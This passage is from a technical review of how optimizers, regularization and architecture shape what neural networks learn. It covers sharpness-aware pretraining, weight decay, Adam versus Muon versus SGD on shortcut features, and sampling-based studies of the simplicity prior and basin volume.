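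Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the idea on language models with 20 to 150 million weights. One of their methods was sharpness-aware minimization, which computes the gradient a short distance uphill and applies it at the original weights. When they fine-tuned 60-million-weight models on code to the same loss, pretraining loss rose by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after pretraining with this method. The advantage persisted when they compared models with equal pretraining loss. Higher peak learning rates, which limit sharpness implicitly, also reduced forgetting, even when they made the pretraining loss worse.

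At larger scale, Watts and colleagues applied the sharpness-aware method to the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo-2-1B. The drop in benchmark performance after fine-tuning was 31% smaller on one mathematics dataset and 35% smaller on an instruction-following dataset, but they report no improvement on a music dataset. The quadratic formula usually overestimated the damage and was less accurate for models pretrained for longer.

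Developers normally lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which lets sharpness rise. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the rate constant in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. Pretraining loss was 0.071 and 0.127 higher, respectively, than with the best decaying schedule, but average scores after fine-tuning were 0.3 and 1.1 points higher. The constant-rate models had lower sharpness, as expected, but the gains in score were small.

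### Weight decay in a single pass

Weight decay is an explicit penalty, not an implicit bias, but varying it shows that pretraining loss can be a poor predictor of a model's later performance. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, varied it in models with up to 4 billion weights. At 20 training tokens per weight, the lowest pretraining loss came at settings between 0.5 and 1.0, well above the usual 0.1. At 140 tokens per weight, closer to current practice, 0.1 gave the lowest loss of the values they tried. Yet at that ratio, models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 did better after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, despite losses of 2.621 and 2.706, against 2.609 for 0.1. Stronger decay also helped when they fine-tuned the models on safety data and scored the harmfulness of the models' answers.

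*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports less favorable results for strong weight decay in single-pass training, where a value of 1.0 gave a higher loss than 0.1 at every compute budget tested. The best value evidently depends on the rest of the training setup.

Han and colleagues also tested whether weight decay pushes the product of the key and query matrices toward low rank, as the nuclear-norm results for attention suggest. Stronger decay did lower the rank, as the theory predicted, and a setting of 1.0 roughly halved it. At the default setting, though, the product stayed close to full rank, so the effect is weak in models trained the usual way.

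### Repeated data

When models train on the same data repeatedly, regularization again helps by preventing overfitting. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that the best weight decay was 1.6 for a model with 300 million weights trained for 16 passes, and 3.2 for one with 1.4 billion weights trained for 8. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that the best value rises with the number of passes. In *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), removing weight decay from ordinary next-token models trained for 96 passes over a billion tokens made both validation loss and benchmark scores much worse.

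Small batches also help again when models train repeatedly on the same data. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained language models with multiple passes over the same billion tokens, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size. For a model with 1.5 billion weights, the best validation loss was 3.124 with batches of 512 sequences and 2.977 with batches of 64. Formulas fitted to single-pass training gave batch sizes about three to five times as large as the best one.

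Late in training, the run with a batch size of 512 had the lower training loss but the higher validation loss, so slow optimization could not explain why it did worse. Batches of 16 did worse than batches of 64 because the additional steps eventually led to overfitting. Min concludes that gradient noise probably acts as a regularizer. When Min added other forms of regularization, the best batch size for the two smaller models rose from 64 to 128, as expected if gradient noise acts as a regularizer. These results agree with those of the golden-path experiments on repeated data, but in a language model about twelve times as large.

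### Whether current training is still single-pass

Single-pass training remains a reasonable first approximation for much pretraining, including that of Olmo 3, but it is becoming less accurate because computing power is growing faster than the supply of good human-written text. Min notes that real datasets already contain repetition, both from natural duplicates and because developers deliberately repeat high-quality documents. A run can therefore be close to single-pass for ordinary web pages but repeat selected mathematics or code many times. Developers of frontier models generally don't publish repetition counts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the training is close to single-pass.

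Single-pass training describes fine-tuning less well. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared many passes over a small set of long reasoning examples with one pass over a larger set, using the same number of updates. Repetition could give better results even when more data was available. The golden-path result gives no reason to expect batch noise to be harmless when examples are repeated.

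Reinforcement learning differs from both single-pass pretraining and fine-tuning because the model generates its own training data. Memorizing a fixed set of answers is therefore less of a concern than in fine-tuning. However, small differences caused by noise can alter the later data, so they could grow instead of averaging out. The golden-path experiments on single-pass pretraining do not test for this, because they drew every batch from the same distribution regardless of what the model did.

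## Experiments that change the optimizer

Most theorems on implicit bias describe gradient descent, and the golden-path experiments varied the batch size without changing the type of optimizer. Developers usually train large models with Adam, and some now use Muon, which DeepSeek adopted for its V4 model. These optimizers turn the same gradient into different steps, and in theory they favor different solutions.

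### How Adam and Muon change the gradient

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients (m) and one of their squares (v). Its step is

w_new = w − ηm/(√v + ε),

where ε is a tiny stability constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient stays at 0.001, both m and √v settle at 0.001 and the weight moves by about η per step. A weight whose gradient stays at 10 also moves by about η. Adam therefore behaves much like the equal-steps optimizer in the two-weight example, and theorists often study that simpler rule, sign gradient descent, in its place.

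Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. It combines recent gradients into a matrix G with singular value decomposition USVᵀ, where S holds the singular values, and changes the weights by −ηUVᵀ, where η is the learning rate. This sets every nonzero singular value to 1, so the step is equally large in every independent direction that G contains. A simplified version, spectral gradient descent, uses only the current gradient and computes UVᵀ exactly, whereas Muon approximates it.

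Suppose a linear classifier starts from zero and trains on one positive example, a matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). The gradient always points along this matrix, so each optimizer's weights keep the direction of its first step:

| Optimizer | Rows of the learned weights, up to scale | How its margin measures the size of the weights | Prediction for a new input with rows (2, −3) and (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
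| Gradient descent | (2, 1), (1, 2) | Square root of the sum of squares | Positive |
| Sign gradient descent | (1, 1), (1, 1) | Largest entry | Negative |
| Spectral gradient descent | (1, 0), (0, 1) | Largest singular value | Positive |

Fan, Schmidt and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *Implicit bias of Normalized Steepest Descent in Multiclass Classification*, proved that for linear classifiers with any number of classes, sign gradient descent and Adam without ε maximize the margin measured by the largest weight entry, while spectral gradient descent maximizes the spectral margin. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* reports a matching experiment on two-layer networks that sorted handwritten digits into even and odd. Gradient descent reached the largest Euclidean margin, Muon reached the largest spectral margin, and Adam and a sign-based optimizer reached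 the largest margins measured by the largest weight entry.

Small details of an optimizer can change which solution it converges to. In experiments by Fan and colleagues, Adam with a nonzero ε first moved toward its own max-margin solution, then toward gradient descent's once the gradients became small compared with ε. Batch size can also matter. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) proves that on one family of datasets, Adam converges to the gradient-descent solution when it processes one example at a time, but not when it uses all the data at every step. In these datasets, all the entries of an input have the same absolute value, so each example's gradient has the same square for every weight, and dividing by √v does not change the direction of the step.

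Muon has a similar complication. The standard code divides the gradient by its length plus 10^(−7), then applies a polynomial five times to approximate UVᵀ. Once the gradient is much shorter than 10^(−7), the result is nearly a fixed multiple of the gradient, so Muon behaves like gradient descent. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proves that, for linear classifiers trained on all the data at once, this version of Muon ends at the gradient-descent max-margin solution. Language-model pretraining probably never reaches this regime, because its gradients don't vanish.

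### Adam and SGD on simple and complex features

These limits give little information about which features of the data a network uses. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Rich and the Simple*, using a two-layer ReLU network and three clusters of points. In one of their examples, the negative class is centered at (−0.375, 0), and the positive class has two clusters, centered at (0.225, 0.3) and (0.225, −0.3). The sign of the first coordinate separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary is bent and uses both coordinates.

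They prove that gradient descent makes every hidden unit point along the first coordinate, which gives a straight boundary. With sign gradient descent, units with positive output weights instead point along (1, 1) or (1, −1), depending on where they started. The two positive clusters push such a unit's second weight in opposite directions, so the gradient for that weight is small. Gradient descent therefore changes the weight only slightly, but sign gradient descent changes it as much as any other weight. A very wide network trained with sign gradient descent predicts the sign of 3x₁ + |x₂|. This rule classifies the point (−0.05, 0.3) as positive, whereas the straight boundary classifies it as negative, even though the point is nearer to a positive cluster than to the negative one.

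The proof assumes unlimited data, a linear loss, fixed output weights and no momentum. When Vasudeva and colleagues trained on 5,000 points with the usual logistic loss and momentum, Adam still learned the bent boundary, but its test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's.

The gap was much larger on data with a misleading shortcut (a spurious feature). In one experiment, images of the digit 0 had a red patch in the corner, while images of 1 and 2 had a green one. When the researchers swapped the colors at test time, a network trained with Adam scored 86% and one trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) scored 66.6%. The SGD network agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for the Adam network, which suggests that SGD had learned a simpler rule.

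Another dataset paired a photograph of a car or truck with a handwritten 0 or 1 that matched the label 95% of the time. On the worst-performing group of images, accuracy was 14.2% with Adam and 0.8% with SGD. After the researchers retrained only the last layer on balanced data, these figures rose to 84.7% and 71.0%. Both networks had therefore learned a good deal about the vehicles that was not reflected in their original outputs. Adam also had better worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks, two of images and two of text. The paper does not conclude that Adam is always better, and it notes that a bias toward simple features can help on ordinary test data.

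### Muon learns strong and weak components together

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, looked for cases in which losing the simplicity bias does harm. They began with a two-layer linear network trained on squared loss, where the data consist of independent components of different strengths. If a component has strength s and the network's version of it starts at a tiny value σ₀, gradient descent with infinitely small steps learns it as

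σ(t) = s / (1 + (s/σ₀ − 1)e^(−2st)).

This takes time roughly proportional to 1/s. With spectral gradient descent, a component's learned strength at time t is the smaller of t² and s, so the component is fully learned at t = √s.

In the earlier matrix-factorization example, the components had strengths 4 and 1 and the factors started at 0.001, so σ₀ is 10^(−6). Gradient descent learns 99% of the stronger component by t = 2.5 and 99% of the weaker one by t = 9.2. With spectral gradient descent (simplified Muon), both components reach strength 1 at t = 1, which completes the weaker one, and the stronger one reaches its full strength of 4 at t = 2. The two optimizers have different time scales, so only the order of learning is comparable. Stopping early gives two equally strong components with spectral gradient descent, whereas gradient descent gives a nearly rank-one solution.

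Gradient descent is slow here because it passes near saddle points, where the gradient almost vanishes even though the loss could still fall. Muon doesn't slow down there because its step doesn't shrink with the gradient. Dragutinović and colleagues derived a similar contrast for a simplified attention layer, in which gradient descent learns one attention head at a time and spectral gradient descent learns all of them together.

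### The digit and the pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues tested whether this account carries over to a nonlinear network by training a small convolutional network with cross-entropy, using either SGD or the full version of Muon. Each training image contained a handwritten digit and one bright pixel whose position also identified the digit. The network could classify ordinary test images correctly using either feature.

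On images where the digit and the pixel disagreed, the network trained with SGD followed the digit more often, and the one trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. SGD also reached a higher peak accuracy on images without the pixel. Adam also did worse than SGD in this test, although it had done better than SGD with the colored patch.

The ranking reversed when the researchers made the pixel brighter. SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helps when the pixel is faint because the digit is then the stronger feature. A bright pixel is stronger than the digit, so SGD learns that shortcut first, and Muon does better because it learns both features at once. The same reversal appeared when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel. This explains how the results for Adam and for Muon can both be right, since a bias toward strong features helps only if those features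 continue to predict the label.

A linear probe could recover either feature from either network, so both networks had learned both features. The optimizer changed how much each feature influenced the answer. Comparing peak accuracy also favors the optimizer with the best single point in training, which an engineer could find only with test images that lack the shortcut.

### Shared structure in the routing task and a small transformer

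The routing task tests whether a network learns one shared solution for many equivalent problems. It has seven input sources, each with its own code for the numbers 1 to 4, and seven output channels. Each number has one correct output vector, regardless of source or channel. All the network's layers are linear, and every route from source to channel passes through one shared hidden layer. Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and channel.

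SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted the training pairings perfectly. The SGD network also gave correct outputs on the 35 unseen pairings, while the spectral network failed on most of them. The SGD network's hidden layer had a rank of about 4, which is all the task needs, and the spectral network had a higher effective rank. With gradient descent, a pathway that serves many pairings collects gradient from all of them and grows faster than a pathway that serves one. Spectral gradient descent removes that advantage by setting the gradient's singular values to 1.

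The last experiment compared full Muon with SGD on a two-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. The model had to continue sequences that went around a cycle of eight numbers in equal jumps, such as 1, 4, 7, 2, 5. It trained on jumps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. On the unseen jump of −2, the SGD model did almost as well as it did on the jump of 2, while the Muon model did poorly.

Adam and AdamW also failed on the unseen jump, so the failure is not specific to Muon. SGD's advantage is fragile. It disappeared when Dragutinović and colleagues switched from squared loss to cross-entropy, added layer normalization, or added the nonlinear layers that normally follow attention, all of which are standard in language models. The experiments took minutes on one GPU, and the researchers acknowledge that they leave open how Muon behaves at larger scale. They cite separate work in which GPT-2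 models trained and fine-tuned with Muon memorized more than those trained with Adam or SGD.

### Whether optimizers change solutions qualitatively

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that different optimizers can reach different solutions. They conclude that researchers should stop judging optimizers mainly by speed and should design some to produce particular kinds of solution. They also point out that an architecture may be able to represent a function that no practical optimizer would find.

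One example is an optimizer that multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's own size. With the power set to 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundred times more slowly than a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights tend to stay small, so engineers can delete many of them after training with little loss of accuracy. In another example, a small network learned three scrambled versions of the handwritten-digit task in turn. It forgot less of the earlier versions when trained with Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how weights affect one another's gradients, than with SGD or AdamW, even from identical starting weights.

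The Shampoo network's representations also had a lower effective rank. In the routing task, however, spectral gradient descent, which is Shampoo without its running averages, gave a higher rank. The running averages may explain the difference, or it may arise because one paper measured representations and the other measured a weight matrix. These results don't support a general rule that optimizers of this type raise or lower rank.

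Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. They accept that a redesigned architecture might achieve whatever a new optimizer can, but argue that the optimizer is sometimes easier to change, particularly when fine-tuning an existing model.

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) provide the best evidence against large differences between optimizers in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations, varying the architecture, optimizer, batch size, weight decay and starting weights, and compared the predicted probabilities of about 150,000 intermediate models. Three dimensions captured 76% of the structure in the distances between models on the training images, and 63% on the test images. The predictions of most networks followed similar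 paths from equal probabilities for every class to the correct labels. Architecture accounted for most of the differences, and networks with the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes.

The optimizer was the next most important factor, although its effect was usually small. In convolutional networks, runs with Adam resembled one another more than they resembled runs with SGD. Adam was also the main reason some models left the common path late in training. For language models, the Nexus experiments agree with the overall result, since AdamW and Muon gave almost the same downstream loss at equal pretraining loss.

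This evidence counts against the idea that each optimizer produces a completely different network. It doesn't rule out the differences that appeared with shortcuts, because Mao and colleagues tested only images similar to the training data. On such images, a network that relies on the digit and one that relies on the pixel would give the same answers. The optimizer's effect is easiest to see when two rules fit the training data equally well, which is also when a forecast of behavior would be most useful.

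### Forecasts that rely on the bias of SGD

An argument that starts from "SGD prefers simple functions" does not automatically apply to a model trained with Adam or Muon. In the linear network, changing the optimizer reversed which component finished first. Many developers use Muon for weight matrices and Adam for the remaining weights. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* proves that, for smooth homogeneous networks, the margin this combination favors depends on the ratio of the two learning rates, so the derivation should include that ratio too.

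A forecast needs the relative strength of the competing features as well as the optimizer, because the comparison between SGD and Muon came out differently with a faint pixel than with a bright one. In a linear network, theorists can calculate these strengths from the data. Dragutinović and colleagues could not measure them directly in the convolutional network, so they assumed curves for the two strengths and checked that the accuracies followed a similar pattern. Their theory explains why the ranking reversed, but it did not predict how bright the pixel had to be for that to happen.

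## Sampling experiments on the simplicity prior of small networks

The experiments with Adam and Muon treat the optimizer as an important source of bias. A rival account places most of the bias in the architecture. It holds that the great majority of weight settings that fit the data compute simple functions that generalize well, so almost any method of finding a fit would end at one of them. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* offers early support for this account. It compares thirteen training methods on one image network, and all thirteen, including two that used no gradients, produced networks that generalized far better than a linear model.

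A more direct test is to draw weights at random, keep only the networks that fit the training data, and compare them with trained networks. If the two groups behave alike, the bias was present before training began.

### The prior over functions

For a given architecture and distribution of initial weights, the prior P(f) is the probability that weights drawn from that distribution compute the function f. Many weight settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others, so P(f) can be very uneven.

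A classifier with two weights shows how this happens. It takes two bits, x₁ and x₂, and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose we draw both weights independently from a bell curve centered at zero. A quarter of the time both are negative, and the output is always 0. Another quarter of the time both are positive, and the output is 1 unless both bits are 0. When the signs differ, four other functions appear, each with probability 1/8. The remaining ten of the sixteen functions on two bits never appear.

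For larger networks, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, rely on a general bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b).

Here K(f) approximates the Kolmogorov complexity of f, which no program can compute exactly. For a function on seven bits, for instance, researchers write out its 128 outputs as a string and measure how much repetition a compression algorithm finds in it. The constants a and b depend on the architecture and the weight distribution but not on f. If a = 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the bound.

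The bound holds because common outcomes have short descriptions. Someone who knows the architecture can list its functions in order of probability and give the most probable ones the shortest codes. A function with probability 1/1,000 then needs a code of only about 10 bits, so it can't be very complex. The bound keeps complex functions from being common, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular simple function is common, and even a uniform prior satisfies it. Researchers therefore have to measure how strong the bias is in a given network.

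### How steep the prior has to be

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. There are about a million at K = 20 and about 10^30 at K = 100. If the prior of each function is proportional to 2^(−αK), the total probability of all functions with complexity K is proportional to

2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K).

The table compares K = 100 with K = 20 for several values of α.

| α | Probability of one function at K = 100, relative to one at K = 20 | Probability of all functions at K = 100, relative to all at K = 20 |
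|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 0.5 | 9 × 10^(−13) | 1.1 × 10^12 |
| 0.9 | 2 × 10^(−22) | 256 |
| 1 | 8 × 10^(−25) | 1 |
| 1.1 | 3 × 10^(−27) | 0.004 |

With α = 0.5, any given simple function is about a trillion times as likely as any given complex one, but there are so many more complex functions that a random network would still almost certainly compute one of them. The two effects cancel only when α is close to 1. If α is much above 1, complex functions become hard to find even when one is needed to fit the data.

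### Comparing random sampling with training

Conditioning on the training data S removes every function that doesn't fit and rescales the rest. For a function that fits,

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. This is Bayes' rule, and the result is called the posterior. Mingard and colleagues compared it with P_SGD(f | S), the fraction of training runs that end at f.

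To count functions, they identified each one by the labels it gives to a small test set, usually of 100 inputs. With two classes, 2^100 (about 1.3 × 10^30) possible functions fit the training data. For each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random weights, usually stopping each run as soon as the network classified all the training data correctly.

Drawing random weights until a network fits thousands of images would take far too long, so the researchers estimated the posterior with a Gaussian process. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, the outputs on any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution with correlations that can be calculated. For squared loss, standard formulas then give the distribution of the test outputs conditional on the training labels. Cross-entropy requires a further approximation, which makes the estimate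 less accurate.

In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units learned to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 10,000 MNIST images and squared loss. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process. The two methods had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian process samples. For these functions, the probabilities under the two methods typically agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function had a probability of about 10^(−30). A few dozen functions made up 90% of the probability under each method.

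This concentration requires a very strong bias. Only about 167,000 of the 1.3 × 10^30 possible labelings have three errors or fewer, while more than half have between 47 and 53. The estimated posterior fell roughly exponentially as the number of errors rose, fast enough to outweigh the much larger number of functions with many errors.

The researchers also found strong correlations for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), for a recurrent network on film reviews, and for a small dataset of radar measurements. Several optimizers related to SGD, including Adam, gave similar results. When the researchers added max-pooling, a standard component of image networks, to a convolutional network, the most accurate function they had found became more probable under both random sampling and training. The match between the two also became closer as the training set grew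 from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

The two methods agreed much less when the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels. Average error was 13.4% for the optimizer and 5.8% for the Gaussian process. Functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the random samples but only 24.3% of the training runs. Mingard and colleagues explain this with an informal argument about volume. If some functions occupy vastly more of the weight space than others, training should usually reach them because more starting points lead to them. Noisy labels make the differences in volume smaller, so the optimizer's own biases have more influence.

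Even with clean labels, the optimizer's settings had effects that the prior cannot explain. When Mingard and colleagues trained with Adam and cross-entropy, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the error from 1.13% to 2.67%. They call such differences second-order, which is reasonable on a scale of thirty orders of magnitude, but an engineer would still see more than twice as many mistakes.

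### Changing the prior in networks that learn Boolean functions

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) changed the prior and recorded the effect on training, because a match between sampling and training doesn't prove that the prior determines the outcome. Their main networks had ten layers and computed functions of seven bits. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The units used tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1. In tanh networks, increasing the standard deviation σ of the initial weights weakens the simplicity bias. Earlier studies had trouble varying the prior because σ barely affects the bias in ReLU networks.

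With σ = 1, the total probability at each level of complexity was nearly constant, as with α = 1 in the table. With σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but this bias was too weak to offset the greater number of complex functions, so random networks mostly computed complex ones.

The researchers trained networks with σ = 1 and σ = 8 on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the networks with σ = 1 made significantly fewer errors. They most often learned a function simpler than the target, while those with σ = 8 typically learned one more complex than the target. Both did poorly on very complex targets. For comparison, a learner that chose uniformly among the 2^64 functions that fit the training data did no better than chance.

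Larger initial weights also change the path of gradient descent, so these results alone don't show that the prior was responsible. Better evidence comes from a calculation that predicts the complexity of the learned function. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random training examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. For ε = 0.1, this is 0.19 with 16 examples and 0.001 with 64. The predicted probability of ending at complexity K is then proportional to

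P(K) × (1 − ε_K)^m,

where P(K) is the total prior at that complexity. For the second factor, the researchers averaged over the five most accurate functions they had found at complexity K. They compared the predictions with 1,000 training runs for each of several combinations of target, training-set size and σ. The calculation captured the main trends, including the shift toward the target's complexity as m increased.

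This is a quantitative prediction that could have failed, and it requires no trained networks. But calculating ε requires the target function, so the prediction can't be made from the training data alone. It also gives a distribution over levels of complexity, each of which contains many functions.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, increasing σ or adding layers to a tanh network likewise worsened generalization. These networks were too large for the full calculation, so the agreement is only qualitative. Mingard and colleagues expect that much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from biases that the optimizer adds to the initial simplicity bias.

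### Guess and check

The Gaussian-process estimates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) avoided the approximation with "guess and check", which draws weights uniformly at random until a network classifies every training example correctly. Chiang and colleagues found that, with few training examples, the resulting networks were about as accurate on test data as those trained with SGD, and concluded that generalization does not depend strongly on the optimizer.

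The method is practical only for tiny datasets. Random labels match all 16 examples in a two-class dataset once in 65,536 tries on average, and all 32 examples in a larger one once in 4.3 billion. Random networks can match more often than random labels, but the number of tries needed still rises exponentially with the number of examples.

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) proved in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* that guess and check generalizes well if a sufficiently narrow network, the "teacher", could have produced the labels. Suppose the network we sample has 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units, one output and no bias terms, and each of its 101,000 weights takes one of 16 values, including zero. If the teacher has only five hidden units, the large network reproduces it if five of its units copy the teacher's and the other 995 have outgoing weights of zero. That fixes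 1,500 weights and lets the other 99,500 take any value, so the chance p of drawing a network equivalent to the teacher is at least 16^(−1500).

Guess and check needs at most about 1/p draws to find a fit, so it effectively chooses from a list of that length. The number of examples needed to choose safely from a list grows with the logarithm of its length. The theorem guarantees an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of examples exceeds

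(−ln p + 3 ln(2/δ)) / ε.

For an error of 10% and δ = 0.05, about 41,700 examples are enough, well under half the number of weights. The proof shows how unused units can create a simplicity bias without an optimizer. It doesn't show that real data have a narrow teacher or that SGD finds the same solutions.

### Evidence that the optimizer still matters

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, attributed the apparent tie between SGD and guess-and-check to a poor choice of initial weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. In their networks, weights this large produce large outputs, so once SGD fits the data, the loss is already low and the gradients are tiny. Training then nearly stops while the margin is still small.

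Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 small convolutional networks for each method, using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original initialization, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check 82.8%. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%, but guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its classifications. SGD also improved almost every network that guess and check had found, even though those networks already fitted the training data perfectly.

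They then varied network size in three architectures, using images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wider networks did better when trained with SGD, but randomly sampled networks performed about the same at any width, so the benefit of width came from the optimizer. Adding layers generally hurt randomly sampled networks and either hurt SGD-trained networks or left them unchanged, which suggests that the effect of depth came from the architecture. But none of the main comparisons used more than 32 training examples, and deeper networks often do better when data are plentiful.

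The volume hypothesis is the idea behind guess and check. In one common version, solutions that generalize well occupy most of the weight space that fits the data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses a broader version, in which volume is the main factor, apart from the loss, in determining which networks gradient descent produces. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) supports the hypothesis with measurements of "poisoned" solutions, which fit the training data but generalize badly. These had much smaller volumes than the solutions training normally finds. Peleg and Hein's results suggest that volume can explain why training avoids terrible solutions, but not why it finds especially good ones.

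### The effect of more data

The size of the training set may explain much of the disagreement. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied networks with up to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. It estimated how many of the weight settings that fit all the training data reach each level of test accuracy. The algorithm flips a few weights at a time and favors accuracy levels it has visited less often, so it also reaches very rare networks. The longest run took 645 hours.

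The most common test accuracy among perfect fits is what random sampling would almost always give. For the base network on MNIST, Pakman and colleagues compared it with gradient descent on the full training set and with SGD, both using Adam's update rule:

| Training examples | Random sampling | Full-batch training | Small-batch training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
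| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

The advantage of training generally shrank as the amount of data grew, in three architectures and on two datasets, but there were exceptions. For the deeper network on MNIST, for example, the advantage of full-batch training rose from 8.3 points at 300 examples to 12.6 at 600. At 600 examples, training still had an advantage of between 5 and 14 points in every case, so these experiments don't show that the advantage eventually disappears.

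Pakman and colleagues also cite work by Yang and co-workers on larger datasets, where typical networks with low training loss often generalized as well as or better than networks trained with carefully tuned SGD. In one example, the effect disappeared in wide networks. The close match Mingard and colleagues found with 10,000 images fits the same pattern. With 16 examples, many functions fit the data, so the optimizer's bias matters a lot. More data rule out most of the functions that generalize poorly, so random sampling is less likely to do much worse than the optimizer.

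### Choosing between rules that both generalize

These experiments compare average accuracy, or the labels that networks give to at most 100 ordinary test inputs. Such comparisons can help explain why small networks generalize at all, but they can't show which of several successful rules a network has learned. For example, if the digit and the bright pixel from the earlier experiment agreed on every test image, Mingard and colleagues' method would treat a network that followed the digit and one that followed the pixel as the same function. Random sampling and training could therefore appear to match perfectly even if random networks mostly followed one cue and trained networks the other.

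Researchers could add test images on which the cues disagree, but they would first have to know which cues to separate. Large test sets are also impractical, because doubling the number of test inputs roughly squares the number of networks researchers must sample.

Agreement to within a factor of ten is also too coarse to choose between rules with similar probabilities. Suppose the prior gives two rules equal probability, but training makes one ten times as likely as the other. The sampling results would predict an even split, but training would find the favored rule 91% of the time. With a = 1 in the bound, a factor of ten corresponds to only 3.3 bits of complexity, and estimates of Kolmogorov complexity from different methods can easily differ by more than that.

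Applying these results to language models requires further assumptions. The sampling experiments draw weights from a simple random distribution and condition on a perfect fit to the training data, which language-model pretraining never reaches. Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, so a prior measured on untrained networks may not describe the functions that fine-tuning is likely to find.

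## Whether a simplicity prior can be computed for a frontier model

For functions of seven bits, Mingard and colleagues could define a complexity measure, estimate the prior probability of each level of complexity, and predict how complex the learned function would be. To make a similar forecast about a frontier model, researchers would need a tractable simplicity prior, meaning one whose complexity measure they can state exactly, estimate for a real model, and use to rank candidate behaviors before the training run that determines which one the model learns.

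Researchers have estimated three measures for language models: the volume of weight space around a trained network, a quantity from singular learning theory called the local learning coefficient, and the length of the shortest description they can find of the model. All three have exact definitions, but none of the works discussed here uses them to rank the behaviors a language model might learn.

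### Basin volume

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose estimate how likely random initial weights are to match a trained network. Two networks match if the KL divergence between their predictions is below 0.01 nats on average. (The KL divergence is the extra loss from using one model's probabilities when the other's are correct, and a nat is about 1.44 bits.)

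The method starts at the trained weights and moves in a random direction until the divergence reaches 0.01, at a distance r. With n weights, the volume of the matching region is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions. The exponent makes this average very hard to estimate. Even with only 1,000 weights, a direction with a 1% larger r contributes about 21,000 times as much. A few directions with large r therefore account for nearly all the volume, and random sampling almost always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose found that the simple estimate is usually too small by millions of orders of magnitude. They improved it by using Adam's record of past gradients to sample flat directions more often. They also measured the volume under the distribution of initial weights, because some weights have no effect on the output and the plain volume would be infinite.

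For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, the estimated probability was one in 10^360,000,000. A probability p corresponds to a description of −log₂ p bits, which here is about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 per weight. That is more than the 32 bits needed to store each weight as an ordinary 32-bit number. The absolute number therefore means little, because either the estimate still misses most of the volume or the distribution of initial weights is a poor code for trained ones.

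Comparisons between networks may be more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image network with 3.4 million weights normally and another with an added objective that made it generalize poorly. The second network ended with the smaller volume, as expected if it had learned something more complex. But its volume was larger for much of training and became the smaller one only after about 30,000 steps, when the network began to overfit.

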